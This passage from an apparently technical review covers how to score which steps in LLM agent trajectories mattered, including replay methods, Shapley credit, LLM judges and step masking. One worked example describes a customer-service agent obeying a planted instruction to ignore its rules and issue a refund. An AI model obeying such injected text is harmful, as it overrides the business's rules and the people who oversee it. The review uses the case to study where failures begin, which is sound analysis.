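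When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL finds features that vary more between steps than within them and ranks records lower if their match depends on those features. It also stores records if they are new, whether or not the attempt succeeded, which removes one source of collider bias.

The method assumes that anything the records from one step have in common is irrelevant, which isn't always true. For an agent that has to cool a tomato, for example, records of other cooling tasks may be the most useful. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose anyway in this test, but the ratio for missing confounders was still 42.5%.

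Memories of successful attempts can mislead an agent even when nobody has planted a pattern. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B on 134 ALFWorld tasks. It completed 72.4% of them without retrieved memories, but only 20.1% when the prompt included trajectories from a pool of 252 successful attempts. GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate also fell with the memories, from 78.4% to 59.7%.

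The main problem was that the action wording in the old trajectories no longer matched what the environment accepted. Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate to 82.1%. Cutting the uncorrected trajectories from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 raised it only to 23.1%, so their length was not the main cause. As in Gu and colleagues' experiment, the names in past trajectories affected whether the agent could act, but here the model was not fine-tuned on those trajectories.

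Li and colleagues also tested the model with only the corrected actions, without the observations that preceded them, and it still completed 79.1% of the tasks. The model therefore seems to have gained mostly from having a sequence of actions to follow, and little from seeing the observations that prompted them.

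## How can replay show whether a step mattered?

Changing a cue in the prompt can show what triggers a tool call. To find out whether the call helped, an experimenter has to change the call itself and see how the attempt would have ended. There are two ways to do this with a software agent.

In fixed-action replay, the experimenter deletes a step from a recorded attempt and re-runs the other actions as recorded, without calling the model. This shows whether the other actions would have completed the task without it. In resampled continuation, the experimenter changes a step and lets the agent choose every later action again, usually over many runs. This shows how the change affects the agent's chance of success, including through its later decisions.

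Replaying the recorded actions without a step can give a different result from letting the agent choose its actions again without that step. Suppose an agent reads a password in a file and then logs in. If the experimenter deletes the reading step, the recorded login still works because the recorded action contains the password. An agent choosing its actions again wouldn't know the password.

### Deleting a step from the recording

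TrajEvolve, the reinforcement-learning method that Wen, Chen and colleagues propose, uses fixed-action replay to find redundant steps in successful attempts. It relies on the idea of a dependent step, a later step that becomes impossible when an earlier one is missing. If D(t) is the set of steps that depend on step t, and V is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails, then step t of trajectory τ is redundant if:

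V(τ without t and D(t)) = 1

The program works through the attempt from the first step to the last:

1. It deletes the step, along with everything it has already found redundant.
2. It replays the remaining actions and drops any that have become impossible.
3. If the task still succeeds, it labels the step and its dependent steps redundant. If the task fails, it labels the step necessary and puts the dependent steps back for separate testing.

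One example comes from ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table.

| Step | Action | Steps that depend on it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Go to drawer 1 | 2 | Redundant |
| 2 | Open drawer 1 (empty) | None | Redundant |
| 3 | Go to drawer 2 | 4 | Redundant |
| 4 | Open drawer 2 (a spoon) | None | Redundant |
| 5 | Go to the countertop | 6, 8, 10 | Necessary |
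| 6 | Take the knife | 8, 10 | Necessary |
| 7 | Go to the sink | 8 | Necessary |
| 8 | Clean the knife | None | Necessary |
| 9 | Go to the side table | 10 | Necessary |
| 10 | Put the knife on the side table | None | Necessary |

The agent can't open drawer 1 without going there, so the first replay leaves out both steps. The task still succeeds, so both steps are redundant. The same happens with drawer 2, so two replays are enough to label four steps. No other step depends on cleaning the knife, because the agent can carry a dirty knife to the table. When a replay leaves out only the cleaning, the task fails, so the cleaning is necessary.

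### Steps that are useless only together

In another of Wen, Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both redundant. But deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, where it can't take the clothes. A failure after deleting one step therefore doesn't prove the step was necessary.

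TrajEvolve can handle this case because it works forwards and keeps its earlier deletions. It deletes the trip to the bathroom first, and the task still succeeds. The agent is then still at the cabinet and doesn't need to return.

The procedure can also mislabel steps that can only be removed together. Suppose a lamp has to stay on, and the agent presses its switch twice. Deleting either press alone leaves the lamp off, so the program labels both necessary, although the agent could have skipped both.

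The order of testing also matters when two steps do the same job. If an agent installs the same package twice, the program can delete the first installation, and the second then becomes necessary. That is a sensible way to shorten the trajectory, but it doesn't mean that the second installation contributed more than the first.

### Training with the labels

TrajEvolve uses these labels in its reward. A completed task earns 10 points minus the share of redundant steps, so the attempt with the knife earns 9.6. Necessary steps also receive extra credit. Every five training rounds, the program edits some earlier attempts by deleting redundant steps, correcting badly formatted actions, or returning to the first error and letting the policy try again. It then re-runs the edited attempts and trains the policy on those that succeed.

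The table gives success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 78.1% | 87.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% |
| RLOO | 74.2% | 81.5% | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 88.3% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| TrajEvolve | 92.2% | 95.3% | 71.9% | 82.0% |

Successful attempts also became shorter, averaging 7.91 steps in ALFWorld and 5.15 in WebShop. These averages were well below GRPO's but only slightly below GiGPO's.

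It's hard to say how much of the higher success rate came from removing redundant steps. Performance fell more when Wen, Chen and colleagues left out the edited attempts than when they left out the extra credit for necessary steps, but the edited attempts include repaired failures as well as shortened successes. TrajEvolve also trained for longer than GRPO, because all the methods ran for the same number of rounds and each TrajEvolve round takes about 1.5 times as long. These results come from reinforcement learning, so they don't show what a student would learn by imitating the shortened attempts.

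### Reads, searches and test runs

TrajEvolve labels all steps that only gather information as necessary without testing them, because a fixed replay can't show whether they mattered. These steps don't change the environment, so deleting them never stops the later recorded actions from working.

In the `parse_date` trajectory, for example, the recorded edit already contains the fix, so a replay would succeed without the search, either opening of `dates.py`, or the test run. If the program dropped every step the replay could succeed without, it would keep only the edit and the submission. With TrajEvolve's default, it would keep all six steps. Neither rule distinguishes the first opening of the file, which showed the agent the code, from the second, which showed it nothing new.

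This matters little in ALFWorld and WebShop, where most actions change the environment. Agents take many more readings in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and Wen, Chen and colleagues kept all these steps. TrajEvolve still had the highest success rate on task variants seen in training, at 95.3%, against 93.0% for GiGPO and 92.2% for GRPO. These success rates don't show whether TrajEvolve reduced unnecessary readings.

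The gap is wider for coding agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reads made up 75% of all steps in a set of failed attempts at GitHub issues. Repeated searches, file views and test runs are the most likely ritual tool calls, and fixed-action replay can't show whether any of them mattered.

Even the drawers in the knife example are a doubtful case. The agent opened them to find the knife, but the program could test these steps because moving and opening things change the environment. The test found them redundant because the recorded agent later went to the countertop, where the knife was, but the agent didn't know that when it opened the drawers. The shortened attempt goes straight to the knife, like the expert in the box game who already knew where the prize was. A policy trained on it might learn that knives are often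 on countertops, or it might learn to search too little.

### Letting the agent choose again

Resampled continuation doesn't hold later decisions fixed. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes software that treats an agent's run as a causal model. In this model, what the agent has seen influences its action, the action influences the tool's result, and the result becomes part of what the agent sees next. An experimenter can intervene at any step in five ways:

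- draw the agent's action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the history
- switch to another model from that step on

To find the cause of a failure, the software keeps every step before a chosen one as recorded, resamples that step, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded run's outcome. It then does the same for the other steps.

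In Shah's main example, a message to a customer-service agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call sends the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent has already made. If the agent starts again from the tool call, with that decision in its history, it will probably call the tool again.

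Suppose the agent falls for the instruction in 40% of attempts and always carries out what it has decided.

| First step drawn again | Attempts that end in a wrong refund | Reduction from the recorded run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Deciding to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Calling the refund tool | 100% | 0 points |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

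Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, because an agent restarted from the lookup also gets to decide again. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision. This step is the point of commitment, the last point at which choosing again could still have prevented the failure.

Shen and colleagues found a similar delay between deciding and acting in real coding tasks. They restarted an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B from different points in 47 failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified and measured how often it succeeded. In one attempt, which concerned a spacing bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5 and in none of 32 from the end of step 6. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had just decided, wrongly, that the fix belonged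 in a different class, and it didn't make its first edit until step 23.

In 35 of the 47 attempts, the largest drop in the chance of success came at or before the first edit. The step with the largest drop was a read in 81% of attempts and an edit in 6%. Resampled continuation can therefore detect a drop at a step that fixed-action replay has to leave out. But each step includes the agent's reasoning as well as its command, so a drop at a read may come from a wrong diagnosis rather than from anything the agent read.

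### Dividing credit between steps

In 30 of the 47 failures Shen and colleagues studied, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Testing steps one at a time can also give misleading totals when it takes two mistakes to cause a failure. Shah handles this with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among its contributors.

The calculation starts with every step free to vary, then fixes the steps one by one at their recorded actions. A step's contribution is the change in the probability of failure when that step becomes fixed. This change depends on which other steps are already fixed, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

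Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The theoretical total of 0.91 implies that each of these steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when drawn again.

| Steps fixed at their recorded mistakes | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Step A only | 0.30 |
| Step B only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

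Fixing step A before step B raises the probability of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Fixing it after step B raises the probability by 0.70. Step A's value is the average of these two increases, 0.455, and step B's value is the same. The remaining step gets zero because it never changes the outcome. The three values add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. Shah's estimates from sampled runs were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

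Testing steps A and B separately and adding their effects would overstate the total effect. If A comes before B, resampling A also lets B vary, which lowers the probability of failure by 0.91. Resampling only B lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, but the probability can't fall by more than 0.91.

Shapley values can also divide credit for a success. Suppose an agent finds a shop's refund period in two documents, either of which would have been enough. Each document looks useless when tested alone, because deleting it changes nothing. If the agent fails when both are deleted, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. This describes their contributions fairly, but it doesn't tell a developer that one of the two searches was unnecessary. Deleting steps in order, and leaving each one out while testing the next, would show that, provided the agent generated its later steps anew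 after each deletion.

With 20 steps, there are more than a million combinations of fixed and free steps, so Shah samples a limited number of orders. Some combinations may also make little sense in a real run, such as fixing an edit to line 40 of a file while letting the agent choose again which file to open. Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

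### Testing a habit

Resampling a step is a poor way to test whether a habit matters. If an agent runs the tests before every submission, resampling that step produces another test run, so the outcome stays the same whether the tests are indispensable or useless. Shen and colleagues' curves share this limitation because they compare each action with what the agent would usually do at that point, not with skipping the step.

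An experimenter can get around this by forcing the agent to do without the step. In the `parse_date` task, for example, the experimenter could block file views for one turn. An agent that hasn't seen the code would have to guess at the edit or find another way to read the file, but one that has already opened the file could go straight to the edit. Comparing the success rate and number of steps with those of unblocked runs would show which opening was useful. The number of steps matters because a blocked agent may open the file one turn later and still succeed.

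Several existing methods change part of an agent's run, though for other purposes. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces single steps in failed runs and re-executes the later ones to find small changes that turn failure into success. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests the effect of information directly by deleting one of ten documents from a search result and letting the agent continue. It attributes any later difference in the agent's behavior to the missing document. If the agent's choices are random, this conclusion also requires continuations with the document left in place, because the agent might have acted differently anyway.

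*AGORA* (2026), which shortens an agent's prompt by dropping old steps, tests whether a past step affects the next action. It asks the agent for its next action four times with the full history and four times without that step, then calculates the share of pairs in which the two actions differ. The test can be applied to reads and searches. But an agent that chooses evenly between two actions would score 0.5 on average even if the missing step were irrelevant. Subtracting the rate at which actions differ under the same history would correct for this. The test also checks only the next action, which may change without affecting the outcome.

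A developer can also judge whether a step mattered without re-running the agent. In *CRISP* (2026), a language model works backwards through a search agent's steps and marks a step redundant if later useful steps already contain its evidence. The model keeps a search result if only that result pointed to evidence the agent needed later. This method can catch repeated searches, but it relies on the model's interpretation of the record instead of an experiment.

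### Cost

Fixed-action replay takes little compute because it needs no model calls. An attempt with 50 steps requires at most 50 replays of 49 actions each, or 2,450 actions. In Wen, Chen and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, these replays took 61 seconds per training round, compared with 117 seconds for generating new attempts. In WebShop, they took 20 seconds, compared with 63.

Resampled continuation takes far more computation. Running 32 continuations from every step of a 50-step attempt would take about 41,000 new agent steps if each continuation were as long as the rest of the original. To reduce this, Shen and colleagues first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. They added more only where the success rate fell or where they needed a more precise estimate. They still needed an average of 331 continuations per failed attempt, including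 about 55 to check labels from LLM judges, and often could not identify the most damaging step exactly.

The test also needs tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150. If an agent always solves a task, or never does, changing a step will usually make little difference to its success rate.

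Showing that a step doesn't matter takes more runs than finding one that matters a lot. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 20% takes about 40 continuations with the step and 40 without it. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes nearly 1,600 of each. A developer who sees no difference in 32 continuations therefore can't conclude that a step is useless.

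### Randomness

Both tests require restoring the agent's environment. Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by running the recorded commands in a fresh container and comparing the output with the record. Of 94 attempts, 70 (74%) replayed exactly. The others printed values that changed between runs, such as random tokens or the order of items in an unordered list.

A saved copy of the environment can also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulation where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored each with the original random seed, and compared what happened next with the original run. The two runs differed for 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and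 for 20 states when they failed 20% of the time.

The saved copies matched the original states byte for byte, but they didn't record the simulation's position in its random number sequence. Restoring that position removed all the differences. Five copies of the same state had agreed with one another even before this fix, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The final grade never changed because the program retried failed calls until they worked, but a language-model agent might respond to a failed call by changing its plan.

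Random failures can differ between resampled continuations, but they should be as frequent as in the original environment. The experimenter also needs to continue some runs from the restored state without changing anything. Otherwise an error in the restoration could look like an effect of the step.

The model also adds randomness. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four repeated calls they could compare gave the same response, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. Shah's software is meant to report how often the model repeats its recorded actions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah gives no figure.

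### Actions that cannot be undone

A developer can't return a real customer or a live website to an earlier state. Shah avoids this problem by using mock tools that give reproducible results.

Mock tools are enough for fixed-action replay if the recording contains every result they must return. An agent that chooses new actions may make a call that isn't in the recording, so the developer has to simulate the result. The experiment then measures the step's effect in that simulation, which may differ from its effect on a real customer. Live web searches raise a similar problem, because the results can change between the original attempt and the replay.

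Restoration can also fail without an error message. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place but also had to reset the simulation's cached database connections before the files took effect. They noticed the problem only because they had compared the restored state with the saved one.

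## Do cheaper step scores find the steps that mattered?

Resampled continuation can take hundreds of runs per failed attempt, and it needs an environment that the developer can restore. Many training methods therefore score steps from the finished record, without rerunning the task with the step removed. They may use an LLM judge's verdict on each step, the model's confidence in its own action, or how likely the action looks once the outcome is known.

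### What the scores measure

An LLM judge reads the trajectory and marks each step as good or bad. It usually marks a step as good if the step made sense given what the agent knew, whether or not it changed the outcome. In the `parse_date` trajectory, a judge could reasonably approve of the test run, although the patch would have been just as good without it. A wrong step can also be harmless, such as a search with a misspelt file name that the agent corrects at once.

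Confidence is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its action. When confidence is low, the agent could easily have acted differently, so low-confidence steps are a plausible place to look for mistakes. But a cloned policy's confidence largely reflects how common the action was in the recorded trajectories, so habitual tool calls should get high confidence even when they don't help.

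The third score has a better theoretical basis. The link between a step's frequency and its success rate, which explained what outcome filtering does, also holds for an action a taken after a history h:

P(success | a, h) / P(success | h) = P(a | success, h) / P(a | h)

Suppose an agent makes a particular edit in 20% of all attempts that reach the same history, and in 30% of the successful ones. The ratio is 1.5, so attempts with that edit succeed 1.5 times as often as the average attempt. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. The ratio measures a causal effect because only chance determines which action a single policy takes from a fixed history.

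Measuring those frequencies would take many attempts from every history. HCAPO, a reinforcement-learning method, uses the model's estimate instead. It adds the final result to the prompt and recalculates the probability the model assigns to the recorded action. This estimate may differ from how often successful attempts contain the action.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested a version of this score. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token after the model has seen the ending, a step's credit is:

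ρ = exp(ℓ/5) / (average of exp(ℓ/5) over the attempt), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

The denominator comes from all the steps in the attempt, not from the same action's probability without the ending. Suppose an attempt has two steps, reopening a file and making the crucial edit. Reopening the file has an ℓ of −0.1 with or without the ending. The edit's ℓ rises from −2.0 to −1.5 when the model is given the successful ending. Only the edit became more likely, but the formula gives it a lower score (0.86) than reopening the file (1.14).

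### How well does replay agree with itself?

Zhang compared the scores with replay in ALFWorld, the simulated household, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent. At each tested step, Zhang used resampled continuation after the recorded action and after each of four alternatives sampled from the agent. The step's measured effect is the success rate after the recorded action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives.

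These measurements are noisy, so Zhang first checked whether they could be reproduced. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 attempts, or 172 steps, and ran 16 continuations of each of the five actions at every step. Repeating this with new random seeds gave two independent banks, with 27,520 continuations in total. The table compares the second bank with the first as more continuations from the first are used.

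| Continuations per action, first bank | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 13.6 points |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 9.2 points |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 7.1 points |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 5.6 points |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a few large effects can dominate it. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the steps. With 16 continuations, the effect sizes from the banks correlated fairly well, but the rankings of all 172 steps correlated poorly. One likely reason is that most effects were close to zero, so their order was largely due to chance.

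The ranking was more reliable within single attempts. The same step mattered more in both banks in 103 of the 150 pairs that had no tie in either bank. But another 108 pairs were tied in at least one bank.

Individual effects were even harder to establish. Only 3 of the 172 had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and the median interval was 59 percentage points wide. The agent had also failed in 30 of the 43 attempts, and repeating a recorded action from those failures led to success only about 4% of the time, so replay had little chance of detecting a step's effect.

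The audit also misses some of the steps that matter most for ritual tool calls. In an earlier and larger set of replays, Zhang excluded 266 of 2,034 steps because the agent did not produce four different valid alternatives even after 300 draws. These steps probably include many where the agent almost always does the same thing, which is where one would look for a habit.

### Comparing the scores with replay

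Zhang tested the scores on that larger set, with three continuations per action. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each step −1, 0 or 1. For each attempt, Zhang calculated the Spearman correlation between a score and the replayed effects, then took the median across attempts.

| Score | Median correlation | 95% interval | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 32 |
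| Hindsight likelihood | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 37 |

The judge's correlation is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0024 after correcting for two tests). The judge may still have little ability to identify which particular steps mattered, because giving lower scores to certain types of action, or to later steps, could produce a similar correlation. When Zhang compared each attempt's correlation with that from a shuffled copy of the judge's scores, the median advantage was only 0.026, and its interval included zero.

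Noise in the replays pulls these correlations towards zero, so the judge's true correlation could be higher than 0.114. When effects were measured with 16 continuations per action, its median correlation was 0.775. But that median covers the 13 attempts in which both the scores and the effects varied enough to calculate a correlation, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.775.

The audit found no detectable relationship between hindsight likelihood and the replayed effects, though noise could hide a weak one. In simulations with known effects, Zhang's test detected a true correlation of about 0.4 in roughly nine cases out of ten, so it would probably have detected a relationship that strong here. This is only a rough guide, because the simulations usually included more attempts than the real comparison and assumed independent outcomes.

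Hindsight likelihood tended to give more credit than replay supported to actions the agent was already likely to take. Zhang put each step's credit and replayed effect on the same scale, subtracted the effect from the credit, and compared the difference with the probability the agent had originally given the action. The median correlation was 0.752. Some of this bias is unavoidable because the score is itself a likelihood, but it is a serious fault in a score meant to find useless habits, since habitual actions are likely ones.

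Zhang found that confidence alone did no better, identifying steps with a nonzero replayed effect at chance level. But each action had only three continuations, so many of those nonzero effects were probably noise, and even a good score might have failed this test.

### Choosing where to try again

A score that ranks steps badly could still be useful if its lowest-scoring step is a good place to restart a failed attempt. To test this on the 30 failures, Zhang used each score to pick the lowest-scoring of the four tested steps, used the first bank of replays to find the alternative action that most often led to success there, and used the second bank to measure that action's success rate.

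| Where the agent restarted | Success after repeating the recorded action | Success after the chosen alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Lowest hindsight likelihood | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| One random step | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Average of all four steps | 4.1% | 7.9% |

Restarting at the step with the lowest confidence and taking another action raised success by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. This gain doesn't show that the score found a step that mattered, because the score only determined where to restart. The action was selected using replays, which could also find a better action at a random step.

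It is fairer to compare the scored steps with the random step when the replays choose the action for both. Confidence and hindsight likelihood were each 3.3 points ahead of the random step, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The judge was 3.5 points ahead, with an interval from 0 to 9.0. Compared with the average of all four steps, the advantages shrank to between 2.3 and 2.6 points, and all three intervals included zero.

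The study was too small to rule out a useful advantage. Zhang estimates that if confidence or hindsight likelihood had a true advantage of 5 points, a test on 30 failures would detect it less than half the time.

Confidence and hindsight likelihood selected the same step in 23 of the 30 failures, which again suggests that they measure similar things. Zhang then removed the ending from the hindsight prompt. This changed the selected step in seven failures, but average success stayed at 10.2%. In a new set of replays with many more steps to choose from, success was 0.8 points lower with the ending in the prompt than without it (interval −5.0 to 3.1). Hindsight likelihood is designed to use the outcome, but neither test found that including it helped.

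### Judges that check other judges

Other studies test whether a score finds the step that caused a failure. Shah cites a step-level accuracy of about 14% for the best LLM judge on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for identifying the agent and step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. Newer models may do better, but a judge whose explanations sound careful can still pick the wrong step most of the time.

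*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FAULT, a method for agents to diagnose their own mistakes. The model reads its finished attempt and the outcome, then lists its errors, each with a type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects any error whose quotation doesn't appear in the step. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation doesn't prove that the step was a mistake or that it affected the outcome.

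FAULT then sets a penalty for each type of error, based on whether attempts with more of those errors fail more often than other attempts at the same task. A type that isn't associated with failure gets no penalty. An otherwise harmless repeated search would therefore go unpenalized, unless the agent has so few steps that repetition makes it fail. ALFWorld agents had a limit of 30 steps in these experiments, so wasted steps could make them fail.

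To check FAULT's penalties, Zhu and colleagues had a separate LLM judge read 300 failed attempts and mark the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT's most heavily penalized step exactly matched the judge's choice in 82 attempts (27%), while GiGPO, which derives credit from outcomes, matched it in 21. Random choices would match in about 10, since failed attempts ran to the 30-step limit.

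The results were similar when Zhu and colleagues scored the full rankings. A method got 1 point if it penalized the judge's step most, half a point if it ranked that step second, a third of a point if it ranked it third, and so on. A step immediately before or after the judge's step also counted as a match. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266.

FAULT clearly agrees with the judge more often than the alternatives do. But nobody re-ran the 300 attempts with the marked step corrected, so the result shows only that two models agree, and models can make the same mistakes about which steps matter. Who&When also differs in that it covers multi-agent systems, so the 27% and the 14% don't measure progress on the same task.

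A developer can ask a judge the counterfactual question directly. In *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a judge writes criteria for a task, marks each one as passed or failed, and then names the steps responsible. The prompt defines a relevant step as one where "removing or changing it would have altered the rubric outcome." The judge decides this from the text alone, whereas replay tests it by experiment.

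Other parts of the prompt lead the judge to depart from that definition. The judge must name at least one step for every passed or failed criterion, even when the agent failed by not doing something. It can't count steps that only provide context, such as reading documentation, unless the criterion is about that behaviour. But deleting such a step could well have changed the result, because an agent that hadn't read the documentation might have called the wrong function.

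Each step's score also rests on little evidence. A step's quality is the share of its cited criteria that passed, and the judge cites the median step for only one criterion, so a single verdict often decides whether the step scores 0 or 1. A step that the judge cites for no criterion receives the average quality of the cited steps, so a superfluous step can still score well. In one logged attempt with seven steps, the judge didn't cite the last step, but it received a quality of 0.61, higher than four of the cited steps. Because the attempt scored above its group's average, the last step also received more positive credit than those four.

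### Can a score help without finding the right steps?

Defenders of step scores can point out that training doesn't need a correct ranking of the steps within an attempt. It needs to make better actions more likely than the alternatives available at the same moment. Suppose a score adds the same amount b(h) to every action the agent could take after history h. In policy-gradient training, the average effect of that addition is:

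Σ π(a | h) × b(h) × ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h) × ∇ Σ π(a | h) = 0

The sum runs over all possible actions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing them all up equally changes nothing. A score could therefore rate every possible action at step 2 above every possible action at step 4, get the order of the recorded steps completely wrong, and still train the agent just as well on average. Zhang accepts this and treats usefulness in training as a separate question.

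The argument holds only for scores whose errors are the same for every action at a given moment. A score that favours familiar actions gives more credit to the habit of opening the file again than to an unusual but better step from the same history, and that error doesn't cancel.

A judge can also help when the outcome provides no information. When all eight attempts at a task succeed, GRPO scores every step zero, but a judge can still penalize a repeated search in one of them. Zhu and colleagues found that 62% of successful attempts received some penalty over FAULT's training run. They also report that FAULT achieved higher success rates in ALFWorld than GiGPO did from the same starting model, even though FAULT's top choice usually differed from the judge's.

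However, better results after training don't show that the right steps got the credit. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that crediting the wrong steps can still improve a policy, and that crediting the right ones doesn't always help. For example, a penalty may help by discouraging long attempts, whichever steps it falls on.

Zhang tried to isolate the effect of hindsight by training two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent for six more updates. Both copies used the same scoring method, but only one copy's scores included information about what happened later. On 128 tasks, that copy was 1.6 percentage points ahead after three updates and 1.6 points behind after six. The run was too short and the signal too sparse to show whether hindsight helps, since only 7 of that copy's 96 groups of training attempts included attempts with different rewards, and fewer than one step in ten received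 any extra credit.

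## Does editing, weighting or pricing steps remove the bad habits?

A developer with a score for every step can use it to weight each step in training or to choose which steps stay in the records. Both change what a student imitates. In reinforcement learning, the developer can instead attach a reward or penalty to steps, which changes the total reward an agent receives for its own attempts.

A good test of whether editing, weighting or pricing steps removes the bad habits would give two policies the same amount of training, one with the change and one without, and count the useless steps each takes. A higher success rate isn't enough evidence, because extra training can also raise it. Shorter runs aren't enough either, because an agent can shorten a run by skipping useful steps.

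### Making a step count for less

Weighted behaviour cloning multiplies each step's loss by a weight w:

L(θ) = −Σ w × log π_θ(a | h)

A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary cloning. A weight of 0 masks the step, so the student isn't trained to produce it. If n(a) is the number of times the teacher took action a after history h, and w(a) is that action's weight, the student with the lowest loss takes the action with probability:

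π(a | h) = w(a) × n(a) / Σ w(b) × n(b)

The sum is over all actions b that the teacher took after that history. Suppose 100 successful trajectories reach the point where the agent has opened `dates.py` once. The teacher then reopens the file in 60 of them and edits it in the other 40, and the edits keep a weight of 1.

| Weight on the second opening | Probability that the student reopens the file |
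| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 |

Masking works here because 40 trajectories show a better action. If the teacher had reopened the file all 100 times, masking would leave no example of what to do at that point. The student would fall back on its earlier training, which may also favour reopening.

Masking removes a step from the loss but leaves it in the context. In the 60 trajectories with a second opening, the student still reads that step before learning to predict the edit. The later actions therefore remain intelligible, whereas deleting a step can leave an edit that relies on text missing from the context. In the P2T experiments on coding records, copying unsupported leaps seemed to do more harm than copying extra steps. But with masking, the student still reads examples of repetition, and it learns many of its edits from histories that it should no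 longer produce.

### Saving the useful parts of failed attempts

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) use masking to learn from failures. They collected 107,185 coding trajectories from two teacher models, 32,536 of which failed. For each failed attempt, they gave the teacher the whole trajectory and the test results, and prompted it to estimate the chance of success at several key steps. They interpolated the values between those steps.

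If V(t) is the estimate just before action t, the action's credit is:

c(t) = V(t+1) − V(t)

The student trains only on runs of consecutive actions whose credit is at least 0.05. It reads the earlier history but doesn't imitate the rest of the failed attempt.

Suppose an agent working on the `parse_date` bug starts with an estimated 0.20 chance of success and ends by editing the wrong function. The table compares a teacher that scores every step with one that scores only the start, the point after the second opening, and the end. It assumes linear interpolation between those three points.

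| Action | Credit if the teacher scores every step | Credit with interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for the function | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Open `dates.py` | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Open `dates.py` again | 0 | +0.10 |
| Edit the wrong function | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Both versions drop the bad edit, but the one with interpolation gives the useless second opening the same credit as the steps next to it, so the student trains on it.

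The estimates are uncertain. Peng and colleagues report that 98.9% of the value curves rise and then fall, and they take this as a sign that the curves track real progress. But if the model's input shows that an attempt failed, the curve is likely to end low even if it doesn't track progress. Resampling continuations, as Shen and colleagues do, would test the estimates directly.

*Orchard* recovers useful steps from failed attempts, but it gives every action in a successful attempt full weight, including useless steps such as repeated file views.

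Peng and colleagues trained one student on 32,000 successful trajectories and another on the same number of successes plus segments from about 32,000 failures. The first solved 59.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 61.2%, a difference of nine or ten issues out of 500.

The second student saw about twice as many trajectories, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of training. More data also helped in Peng and colleagues' other experiments, where doubling a random sample of successful trajectories from 1,024 to 2,048 raised the score from 50.3% to 52.8%. The segments are short, typically about two steps before merging with the surrounding context, so the second student had much less than twice the material to imitate. Still, a fairer control would have added 32,000 more successes, which they had, or randomly chosen segments from the same failures. The comparison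 also measures only issues solved, so it can't show whether either student repeated itself less.

### Weighting steps by the clues they find

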